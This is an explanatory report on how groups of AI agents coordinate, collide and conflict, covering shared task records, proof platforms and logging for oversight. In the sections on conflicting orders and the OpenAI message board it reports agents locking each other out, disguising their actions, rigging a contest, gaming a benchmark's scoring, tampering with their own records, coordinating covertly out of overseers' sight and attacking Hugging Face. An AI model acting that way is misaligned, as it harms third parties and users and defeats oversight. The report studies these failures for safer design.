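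| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

On average, parallel work took 13.1% longer. Pugachev argues that the agents coordinated well and took longer because they wrote more code, noting that they were faster per character on five of the six applications. But the extra code justifies the longer wait only if it improves the application. A language model rated the parallel versions 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality, and no human checked its ratings.

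The copies merged without a single failure, so every agent ended up with the same text, but that text could still contain two declarations of one variable or a function that expects the wrong type of data. Pugachev estimates from an inspection of 60 runs that 5–10% had conflicts of this kind. He also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These can't be conflict rates if the overall rate is 5–10%, so the estimate is uncertain. The experiment didn't compare CRDTs with lock files or Git, so it can't show which is better.

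### A graph of open statements

Mathematical proofs suit a shared record unusually well because a computer can check each entry. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. The agents worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

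Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed. The agents had some success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that the agents also lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

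The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the procedure:

1. An agent posts a statement that needs a proof. Nobody can edit it afterwards.
2. An agent proves the statement on the assumption that certain smaller statements are true, even if they are still open.
3. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from those assumptions.
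4. Other agents prove the smaller statements or split them further.
5. When the last of them has a proof, the platform marks the larger statement as proved.

For example, agents using the platform split the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about networks shaped like cubes in many dimensions, into three main lemmas and a small connecting one. An agent could prove a lemma about matrices without downloading or compiling the main theorem. This depends on the rule against editing, because the main proof might no longer follow from the lemma if someone changed it later.

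Agents could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready for work, so no agent had to remember the whole project. Each statement and each proof also had its own file. When agents edit shared files, a change to one lemma can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Other large projects control this by merging changes through Git, but a maintainer or an orchestrator must approve each change, which creates a queue.

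Two agents can still write the same lemma in forms that don't fit each other's proofs. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk with milestones, a list of important statements whose wording a person has approved. Agents also correct each other. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent disproved a statement that another had used in its proof, and the statement's author added the missing condition and posted the new version.

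Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows both reliable and outdated traces. On the fifth evening, three agents independently read within 25 seconds of each other that a central theorem had the status "proved". That morning, the shared plan still gave an estimate of "1–3 weeks" for the rest of that part of the argument. A "proved" status doesn't need to expire, because a proof of a fixed statement stays valid, but an estimate should be dated and given less weight as it ages.

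The run took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines of Lean. Humans wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the theorem, but they occasionally set priorities. The change from failure to success is good evidence that the graph helped, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents also got a new harness (the software that runs them and connects them to their tools).

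### One thousand agents and a database

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than before. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was one-seventh as long. The agents were monitored, and each had its own virtual machine because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk or processing power at about 100 agents.

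The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work in a shared SQL database, which can process many simultaneous changes without mixing them up. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own branch of a Git repository and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them.

This was only partly decentralised. Anthropic named one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers. It told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. The helpers' use of claims suggests they chose some tasks themselves, but the account doesn't show which tasks they chose and which the lead assigned.

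The database doesn't account for the whole saving either, because the agents also ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas proved in the first run and a list of 60 statements outlining a route to the theorem. The second run does show that a capable model can manage a very large proof with an ordinary database, once someone has supplied the main intermediate statements.

### A checklist for a task record

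These projects suggest five things that a shared task record needs:

| Item | Rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim | Check that the task is open and record the new owner in one step | Two agents start the same task |
| Expiry | Reopen the task if the owner stops renewing its claim | A failed agent blocks the task |
| Dependencies | List what the task needs and what needs it | Agents start too early or lose track of the project |
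| Authorship | Record which agent made each change, and when | Nobody can trace an error or judge the age of a note |
| Proof of completion | Accept "done" only with a result that a test or checker has passed | Later work builds on a false mark |

Suppose an agent tries to claim the task of adapting an online shop's invoice templates to several currencies. The record lists the task as open and shows that the common format for amounts of money, which the task depends on, is finished. The agent asks the database to enter its name only if the task is still open. If another agent sends the same request a moment later, the task is no longer open, so the database changes nothing.

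A claim's expiry time has to suit the work. CodeCRDT reopens a task after 120 seconds, which is longer than the average run for any of its six applications, so a claim left by a failed agent could hold up the whole job. An agent working for an hour on an invoice template could renew its claim every five minutes and lose it after missing two renewals. A slow agent may submit its result after losing its claim, so the database should accept results only from the task's current owner.

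Agents can coordinate through stigmergy without knowing who made each change. Heylighen writes in *Stigmergy*, "It does not matter who makes a mark or who perceives it." But oversight requires a record of which agent made each change, because someone who finds a wrong total on an invoice must be able to trace the change to the agent that made it and check what else that agent changed.

Passing a test shows that a task is complete only if the test checks the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a separate agent therefore translates each important statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and a person compares the translation with the source. For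 the invoices, a person could work out a few totals by hand in each currency and add them to the test before any agent claims the task.

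## Preventing duplicated work, congestion and conflict

Claiming tasks can keep two agents from working on the same one, but it doesn't limit how often agents call a shared service, and it can't resolve contradictions between their instructions. Similar agents are especially prone to duplicated work and congestion because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Contradictory instructions cause conflict even among dissimilar agents, and often only a person can resolve it.

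### Why similar agents collide

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a minimal example. Two identical robots start midway between two charging bays, each with room for one robot, and any fixed rule they share sends both to the same bay.

Language-model agents are less rigid, but Anthropic points out that they differ only in their model, context and surrounding software. When all three match, agents often act alike even if they have a huge number of options.

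Suppose 30 agents choose among 30 tasks. If each picks at random, the chance that nobody picks a given task is (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36, so the group covers about 30 × (1 − 0.36) = 19 tasks. If the agents all reason identically, they all pick the same task, so the group covers only one.

Random choice almost never gives a perfect division either. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider N agents that choose independently among K tasks, all with the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

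(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent independently chooses a task at random, the probability that they all choose different tasks is one half for two agents and two tasks, but about one in 780 billion for thirty agents and thirty tasks. Having more tasks than agents makes duplication much less common. Thirty agents choosing at random among 300 tasks would cover between 28 and 29 different ones on average.

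In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". The shared name suggests that most agents began with the same part of the game, though it doesn't prove that their code was the same.

Being able to communicate did not stop agents from choosing similar projects. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different contexts and often different models.

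### When everyone wants the same resource

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they ran background programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Asking more often can help a single agent get the next opening, but when every agent does it, the advantage disappears and the requests clog the system.

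*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) measured overload in a simpler setting. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They saw recent demand but could not communicate. The paper's calculated baseline assumes that each agent requests a unit with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. Three agents sharing one unit would then overload the resource in 25.9% of rounds, and four sharing two units would do so in 31.25%.

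The language models did worse. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%, though other conditions also varied between these runs and the models are now old. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloading to the models reasoning similarly about the same history. Agents that all follow the same random rule avoid this problem because their draws are independent.

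The scoring rule probably also contributed to the gap between the models and the baseline. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room and for staying out when there wasn't. Suppose three self-interested agents share one unit and each requests it at random, with probabilities set so that no agent could gain by changing its own. Each then requests the unit half the time, and they overload it in half of all rounds.

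### Giving agents a way to differ

Giving agents different names or roles does not keep them from conflicting unless the names or roles also determine who does what. Yuan and colleagues gave two agents ten steps to collect eight balls without exchanging messages. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. When the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, was set to zero, the agents never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Each time they chose the same ball, both revised their choice in the same way and conflicted again.

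A higher temperature led the agents to choose different balls on some steps, but not reliably. It also hurt performance in a second version of the game, where both agents had to choose the same ball. Two agents choosing at random among eight balls pick the same one only one time in eight, so randomness can help agents divide up work but makes it harder for them to join the same task.

Yuan and colleagues also asked each agent to predict the other's choice and respond to it, which helped the agents divide the balls. But an agent that predicts an identical partner mostly repeats its own reasoning, and the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the balls, compared with more than 90% when they had to agree.

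A better prompt told each agent to judge from the scene whether the team should split up, converge or take turns, then to work out a division for the whole team and do the part that matched its role. For example, the Leader could start with the leftmost ball and the Follower with the rightmost. Across the benchmark, which mixed both kinds of task, success rose from 71.1% with the prediction prompt to 99.6%. The method relies on all agents seeing the same scene. Programming agents often see different versions of the code, so they could work out divisions that don't match.

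Some models find such rules unaided. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in a ring and asked each to choose between two colours so that it didn't match its neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch at once, they match again and can repeat this forever. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the loop by waiting a turn before switching, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano mostly stayed in it. In a brief further test, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch and the others stay.

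A designer can build this in rather than wait for a model to discover it. A simple program that changed colour with a probability of 0.3 came closer to the best possible result than o3 on all three sizes of ring, although o3 was less likely to disturb a good arrangement. If three matching agents follow that program, the chance that some switch while others stay is 1 − 0.3³ − 0.7³ = 63% on each step.

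### What each remedy costs

**Random tie-breaking** takes little computation and needs no messages, but it doesn't account for which agent is best at a task. It works best when combined with claims. If one agent keeps each chosen task and the rest draw again from the unclaimed ones, about 11 of the thirty agents in the earlier example have no task after one draw, four after two and one after three. Ordinary software should make the draw, because copies of a model that choose by reasoning may reason alike and pick the same task. Mori and Johnson similarly recommend leaving high-level reasoning to the language model and randomising the execution.

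**Staggered starts** let each agent see the claims of those before it. With ten seconds between starts, the last of thirty agents begins after nearly five minutes. That delay hardly matters in a twelve-hour project but is too long for a two-minute job. Agents can also end up acting at the same time later, for example when they all retry a service that has just recovered from a failure.

**Random waiting after a collision** makes repeated collisions less likely. If two agents collide and both wait exactly five seconds before retrying, they collide again. If each instead waits one or two seconds at random, they collide again half the time. Doubling the range to four seconds and then to eight cuts the chance to a quarter and then an eighth, so only one pair in 64 is still colliding after three retries. The drawback is that delays grow when the system is busiest.

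**Quotas** limit the damage even if agents still behave alike. Limiting each agent in the job-queue experiment to one request every ten seconds, instead of 30 a second, would have cut the total from 2.4 million requests to 8,000 over the same period. However, a fixed quota can make an agent with urgent work wait while another leaves its share unused. The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that such limits should be built into the system, where agents can't relax them.

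**Varied models or prompts** are a less dependable remedy than they seem. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that even different language models produce very similar outputs. Mori and Johnson gave their agents six different personalities, including a cautious one and a contrarian, and the groups still overloaded the resource more often than the random baseline did. Variety also adds combinations to test, and agents that reason differently may fail to agree on a division when they need one.

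**Claims** on tasks prevent duplicated work regardless of how the agents reason, as long as each claim is atomic and every agent checks it. But the group then depends on a shared record that must stay available, and agents may have to wait for access to it, as Cursor's agents did when they shared a locked file.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

None of these remedies helps when agents have instructions that can't all be carried out. Anthropic studied this by running three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines and telling each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

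With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's programs and access and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- Force: an agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to take part any further.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
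- No settlement: the agents were still in conflict when the time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologised in notes or commit messages, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

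The 98% figure overstates Mythos 5's restraint. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and then undid its actions. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces because they ended in one.

A truce between agents can also fail the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that two of the three users then got nothing they had asked for.

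The same post cautions against using these percentages to predict how often agents will conflict in practice. The researchers deliberately set contradictory tasks, gave the agents administrator rights and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, so such conflicts do occur outside the laboratory, but their frequency is unknown.

### Why skill did not settle conflicts reliably

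The newest model reached the most truces, so greater ability may well help agents resolve conflict. But Anthropic found that the Mythos models did not consistently handle conflict better, since they often locked the other agents out before looking for a constructive solution. Being better at carrying out plans can also let a model carry out a forceful plan faster.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the escalation. First, some models rarely considered what the other agents were trying to do, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated most for this reason. Second, developers want agents to overcome obstacles without help, and an agent that does this well may treat another agent's legitimate work as an obstacle. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, calls this overeagerness and expects that, as training becomes more aggressive, subtle mistakes in instructions could start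 conflicts even among agents meant to cooperate.

Training agents to give way more easily would not solve the problem, because the agents that lost the language contest did give way, and in doing so dropped their users' requests. Anderson describes the difficulty as keeping agents committed to their assigned goals without making them so eager that they take extreme action. Even a perfectly considerate and skilled agent would have had to ask which language the organisation wanted, because nothing on the four machines showed it.

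### How the failures appear in the logs

| Failure | What the log shows | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Several agents start the same task or create the same name within moments | Add atomic claims and random choice |
| Congestion | Requests rise while the number of accepted jobs stays flat | Set quotas and random waiting times |
| Conflict | A file or setting switches back and forth between the same states, or one agent stops another's program or removes its access | Pause the agents involved and ask a person |
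| A truce that drops a task | The agents report an agreement, but one principal's task has no result | Compare the result with every original instruction |

To measure duplicated work, the operator can divide the number of different tasks chosen by the number of agents. If there are as many tasks as agents and the agents choose at random, the result is about 64%. A much lower figure suggests that the agents are reasoning alike and that the duplication won't go away by chance.

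Duplication and conflict can both produce rejected changes, so the operator has to read the changes to tell which occurred. Agents that duplicate work write much the same thing, while agents in conflict undo each other's results. Some agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their work as another agent's, so the platform should record who made each change rather than rely on the name an agent gives.

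### When an agent should stop and ask

Agents can decide whether to wait or ask by checking whether both could finish if they took turns. Two agents that need the same test server can both finish, so the later one should wait or choose other work. But if the finance department's agent must store all of an online shop's prices in euros, and the shop team's agent must store them in each customer's currency, whichever goes second undoes the other's work. Claiming the task would only let the first agent to claim it decide the outcome, so both agents should stop and ask.

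*The Agents Called a Truce* lists three conditions under which an agent should stop and return the decision to a person: conflicting instructions, repeated overwriting, and uncertainty about what counts as an acceptable result. The language contest suggests adding a fourth, any agreement that would leave a principal's instruction unfulfilled. An agent should also ask before removing another agent's access or stopping that agent's program, even if it has the technical permission.

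The post argues that agents' own judgment is not enough to enforce these conditions, because some agents apologised only after they had fought. Software can count how often two agents reverse each other's changes to the same file and pause both after, say, the second reversal. A lower limit would interrupt people over ordinary corrections, and a higher one would let more damage build up.

The paused agents should leave the last working version in place and continue only with tasks that the dispute doesn't affect. Their question to the person should include both instructions, who gave them and what has already changed. If the finance department and the shop team have different managers, the agents should send the question to someone with authority over both.

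## When agents start coordinating unasked

Most of the groups described so far worked together because someone set them up to do so. Agents meant to work alone can also start coordinating if they have a shared medium.

### Four agents and one store

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled case from Tampere University in Finland. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store where they could save values under names they chose. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, useful for avoiding repeated calculations. It never mentioned other agents, although all four used the same store.

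Two of the agents could not finish alone. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent A had to add up the digits of 659838 and agent B those of 861298. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Agents C and D each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence, for which they needed no help. The run took just under three minutes:

1. All four agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
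2. A saved its sum, 39, and B saved its sum, 34, each under the symbol used in the task. C and D both chose the name "eighth_term", so D's answer of 77 replaced C's answer of 52.
3. A and B listed the store again and saw a name for the half they lacked.
4. Each read the other's value.
5. Each listed the store once more.
6. Both submitted 39 × 34 = 1,326, the correct answer.

C also read an entry by another agent when it looked up "eighth_term" and got 77. It judged the value wrong and submitted 52.

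The researchers ran each condition 50 times with fresh numbers. A colleague who had never had access to the original system rebuilt it from a written protocol and ran the same conditions. The table gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Store | Told to "check your workspace again before submitting" | Runs where an agent read another's entry | Runs where A and B both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
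| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The private store looked exactly like the shared one to the agents, so the sharing itself must explain the difference in success.

Few designers would expect a routine reminder to double-check one's work to have this effect, but the instruction to check again mattered because of timing. Every agent that needed a partner's half looked in the store at the start, when there was nothing to find. With the instruction, 99 and 97 of the 100 such agents listed the store again after the partner had saved its half. Without it, none did. Fewer agents saved anything without the instruction, too. At least one of the pair saved a value in all 50 runs with it, but in only 28 and 23 runs without it.

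In the original system, agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read what other agents had saved in every valid run, while those running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash never did. The smallest OpenAI model did so in 45 of 49 runs, so a model's size or price did not predict this behaviour. The main difference was whether the agents saved their half. Gemini 3.7 Flash saved nothing in 100 runs, but when the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, its agents found them and succeeded in all 50 runs. A model that appears not to coordinate may therefore start as soon as another agent saves something useful, so Abrahamsson and colleagues advise separating agents' stores instead of relying on a model's usual behaviour.

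The rates depend on the set-up. When the colleague wrote new task wording, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs, although the model was also using a lower reasoning setting. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, removing the instruction cut the number of runs with reads from 33 to 11 in the original system but had no clear effect in the rebuilt one, where badly formatted replies had disqualified many runs. The experiment paired only copies of the same model, and the tasks named both halves, which gave the agents a common vocabulary.

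### What the reads show about intent

A read across agents shows only that one agent got a value another had written, whether or not they were coordinating. C's read of the wrong answer therefore counts the same as A's read of the half it needed. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 nano appeared to coordinate in 17 runs, but in 15 of them the agents had saved values under the same common name, such as "calc", and got back a value that another agent had written over their own.

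The drop from 49 and 47 successes to none with a private store shows that the values influenced the answers, but not that any agent saved a value for another to find. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, as agents keeping notes for themselves would. But they couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so agents hoping that another agent would read their values would have done the same.

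Of 381 agents that needed a partner's half and read another agent's entry, 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process in their recorded reasoning, and none of those 21 ran GPT-6 Astra. All but one of the mentions came before the agent had seen anyone else's entry, so the idea probably came from the wording of the task. Most of the agents seem to have been looking up a missing variable. To test for intent directly, researchers would have to vary what the agents know about who else can read the store.

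### The message board at OpenAI

Intent is clearer in the incident that prompted the experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another built an organisation in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

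OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a test program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for other ways to get a passing score. Each agent ran in a separate environment, but all fetched software packages through the same repository, and some noticed traces of other agents in its cache.

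On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for ideas in the cache. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those whose motives the investigators examined wanted to know how the benchmark scored its tasks. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

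These agents knew there were other agents. When one discovered the board, it reasoned, "We've found other agents!" They wrote about 25,000 messages addressed to a particular agent or in reply to one, which is clear evidence that they wrote to be read.

Such boards had appeared before. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents using an improvised message board, but decided not to stop the evaluation. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the old messages. It restarted the experiments the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were posting again. The agent that created the main board that evening did not know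 that others had already started a smaller one.

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have done this. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were supposed to be separate.

### How the agents divided the work

The agents first needed a way to address each other, so they chose names. The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Each name usually referred to the same agent throughout, though there were some cases of mistaken identity. Agents that discovered they had the same task formed "exact task teams" to work on it together.

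One such pair produced the most important early coordinator. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. It chose a similar name, which the investigators print as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of it. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] then told other agents which parts of the work to take and which to leave to others. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned.

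PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments. They made up about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

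The group appointed some agents as recruiters. It wanted to run experiments that might cause the agent running them to fail its own task, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. This resembles giving a job to the lowest bidder, except that recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told it that the result could "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The volunteer apparently decided to go ahead.

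Agents sometimes started projects without being assigned to them, and assigning an owner did not always get a project finished. On 9 July, one agent proposed working out how the benchmark scored its tasks, and others joined in without instructions. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] appointed a series of owners, who recruited more volunteers. PHASEONE[big] also assigned an owner to a project to predict when the agents' virtual machines would restart. That owner made little progress, and a different agent later built a working monitor.

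The attack on Hugging Face grew mainly because its early results attracted more agents. Early on 11 July, one agent posted a result that another reproduced, and hundreds left other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. Successful foragers draw more ants out of the nest in a similar way. Agents that joined often specialised in particular "lanes" of the work, and several new coordinators assigned other agents to these lanes.

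The group had no bids, payments or penalties, and agents usually shared findings without any clear benefit to their own task. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless noticed no free-riding. Training may explain this. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. The investigators heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher but could not test it.

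After reading a paper about the benchmark, the agents became convinced that a scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not used such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. Dividing the work more skilfully would not have corrected their shared belief.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

As more agents came to depend on the same files and tools, they developed rules for using them. An owner was responsible for a shared item or project. A HOLD asked others to pause or leave something alone, a VETO blocked a proposal, and a STOP called off an action. These rules served some of the same purposes as the claims in a task database, but no software enforced them.

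In one case, a team of agents coordinated well by improvising an expiry rule for an unresponsive agent's claim to a file. The file, which the team relied on, disappeared, and its owner, agent B, did not respond. Agent D had a spare copy, but the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. D looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

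In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, got no reply, and went ahead. Elsewhere, an agent found that somebody had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, and rushed to change it back before the wrong version could run. One agent remarked that many others were violating a hold it was still observing.

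Agents could also veto an action on ethical grounds. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet the agent that vetoed it had also made the discovery that set off the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' objections also never reached anyone outside the group. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent did.

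Agents developed other customs in response to congestion and confusion. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and one agent created a mailbox for replies, but no one used it. Another agent apparently reinvented the mailbox about five hours later, and this time the idea spread. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

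### How decentralised the group was

The group was decentralised in the usual sense, because no single agent assigned all the work. Even its busiest early coordinator sent only a minority of the assignments, and many agents chose their own work. When Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. Across the whole board, messages that shared information or ideas outnumbered those classed as coordination by about ten to one.

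But the group was hierarchical, with chains of delegation that resembled those of the Contract Net. Leadership changed with the work. PHASEONE[big] directed much of the early research but was not one of the main coordinators of the attack.

Information was more concentrated than decisions. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the repository. Anyone could have read or closed this one board, though it was probably too large for any agent to follow everything on it.

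The end of the attack doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. The eleven that investigators identified as most important had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. However, a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack had not produced the information the agents were looking for. On 13 July, before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, a new coordinator was already directing some of them.

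### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' review. They had seven questions to answer. The scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later.

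The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, which the investigators warn may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. The investigators also ran a scan for team structures but had time to read little of the output, so the account of how the agents organised themselves relies heavily on selected cases. Some agents had also interfered with their own records, so the transcripts are unreliable in places.

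The data were fairly complete by the end. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the interpretation of what the agents were doing.

Critics objected that a company under investigation should not choose the dates and questions, remove passages before publication, or decide whether to invite the same people back. Some argued the result should not be called independent. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team to return when its data proved incomplete.

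Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what they note. The restrictions matter most for the questions they were not allowed to pursue, including why the agents were so ready to work for one another.

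## Recording interactions and reading them as a network

Wijk and colleagues could trace most of the messages at OpenAI to the actions behind them because the company had kept transcripts. But each transcript covers only one agent, so they had to reconstruct how the group interacted afterwards. An operator who records interactions as they happen can see how the group works while there is still time to correct it.

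### What to record

Most agent platforms already produce four kinds of record, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*: plans and reasoning, tool calls, messages between agents, and system events such as errors and retries. These can miss influence that passes through a shared store. In the Tampere experiment, a plain log of tool calls would show that agent C looked up its own entry, but not that agent D had overwritten it. A group that shares files or a database therefore needs more detail:

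- Identity: which agent acted, as established by the platform, since agents have posted under each other's names.
- Messages: the sender, the recipient and the content.
- Reads and writes: the item, its version and, for each read, which agent wrote the value that came back.
- Claims: when an agent took, renewed or released a task, and when a claim expired.
- Delegations: a task number that stays the same however often the task changes hands, with the name of each agent that passes it on.
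- Time: when each event happened. Clocks on separate machines can disagree, but a read always comes after the write it returned, so the reads and writes help to fix the order.

Reid and colleagues suggest that every hand-off between agents include a short summary for human readers that states the objective, the two agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. A reviewer can then follow the work without opening every message. Reid and colleagues also advise developers to keep the content of agents' messages, and any scores from monitoring software, out of the rewards used in training. Otherwise, training could teach agents to satisfy the monitor or avoid it.

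### A network of six agents

Suppose six agents are adapting an online shop to several currencies. A plans the work, B writes the price calculation, C writes the checkout, D reviews changes, E merges them and F tests the result. The table shows how many tasks each agent in the left column handed to each of the others in one day.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
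| A (planner) | – | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (prices) | 0 | – | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C (checkout) | 0 | 0 | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| D (reviewer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 9 | 0 |
| E (merger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |
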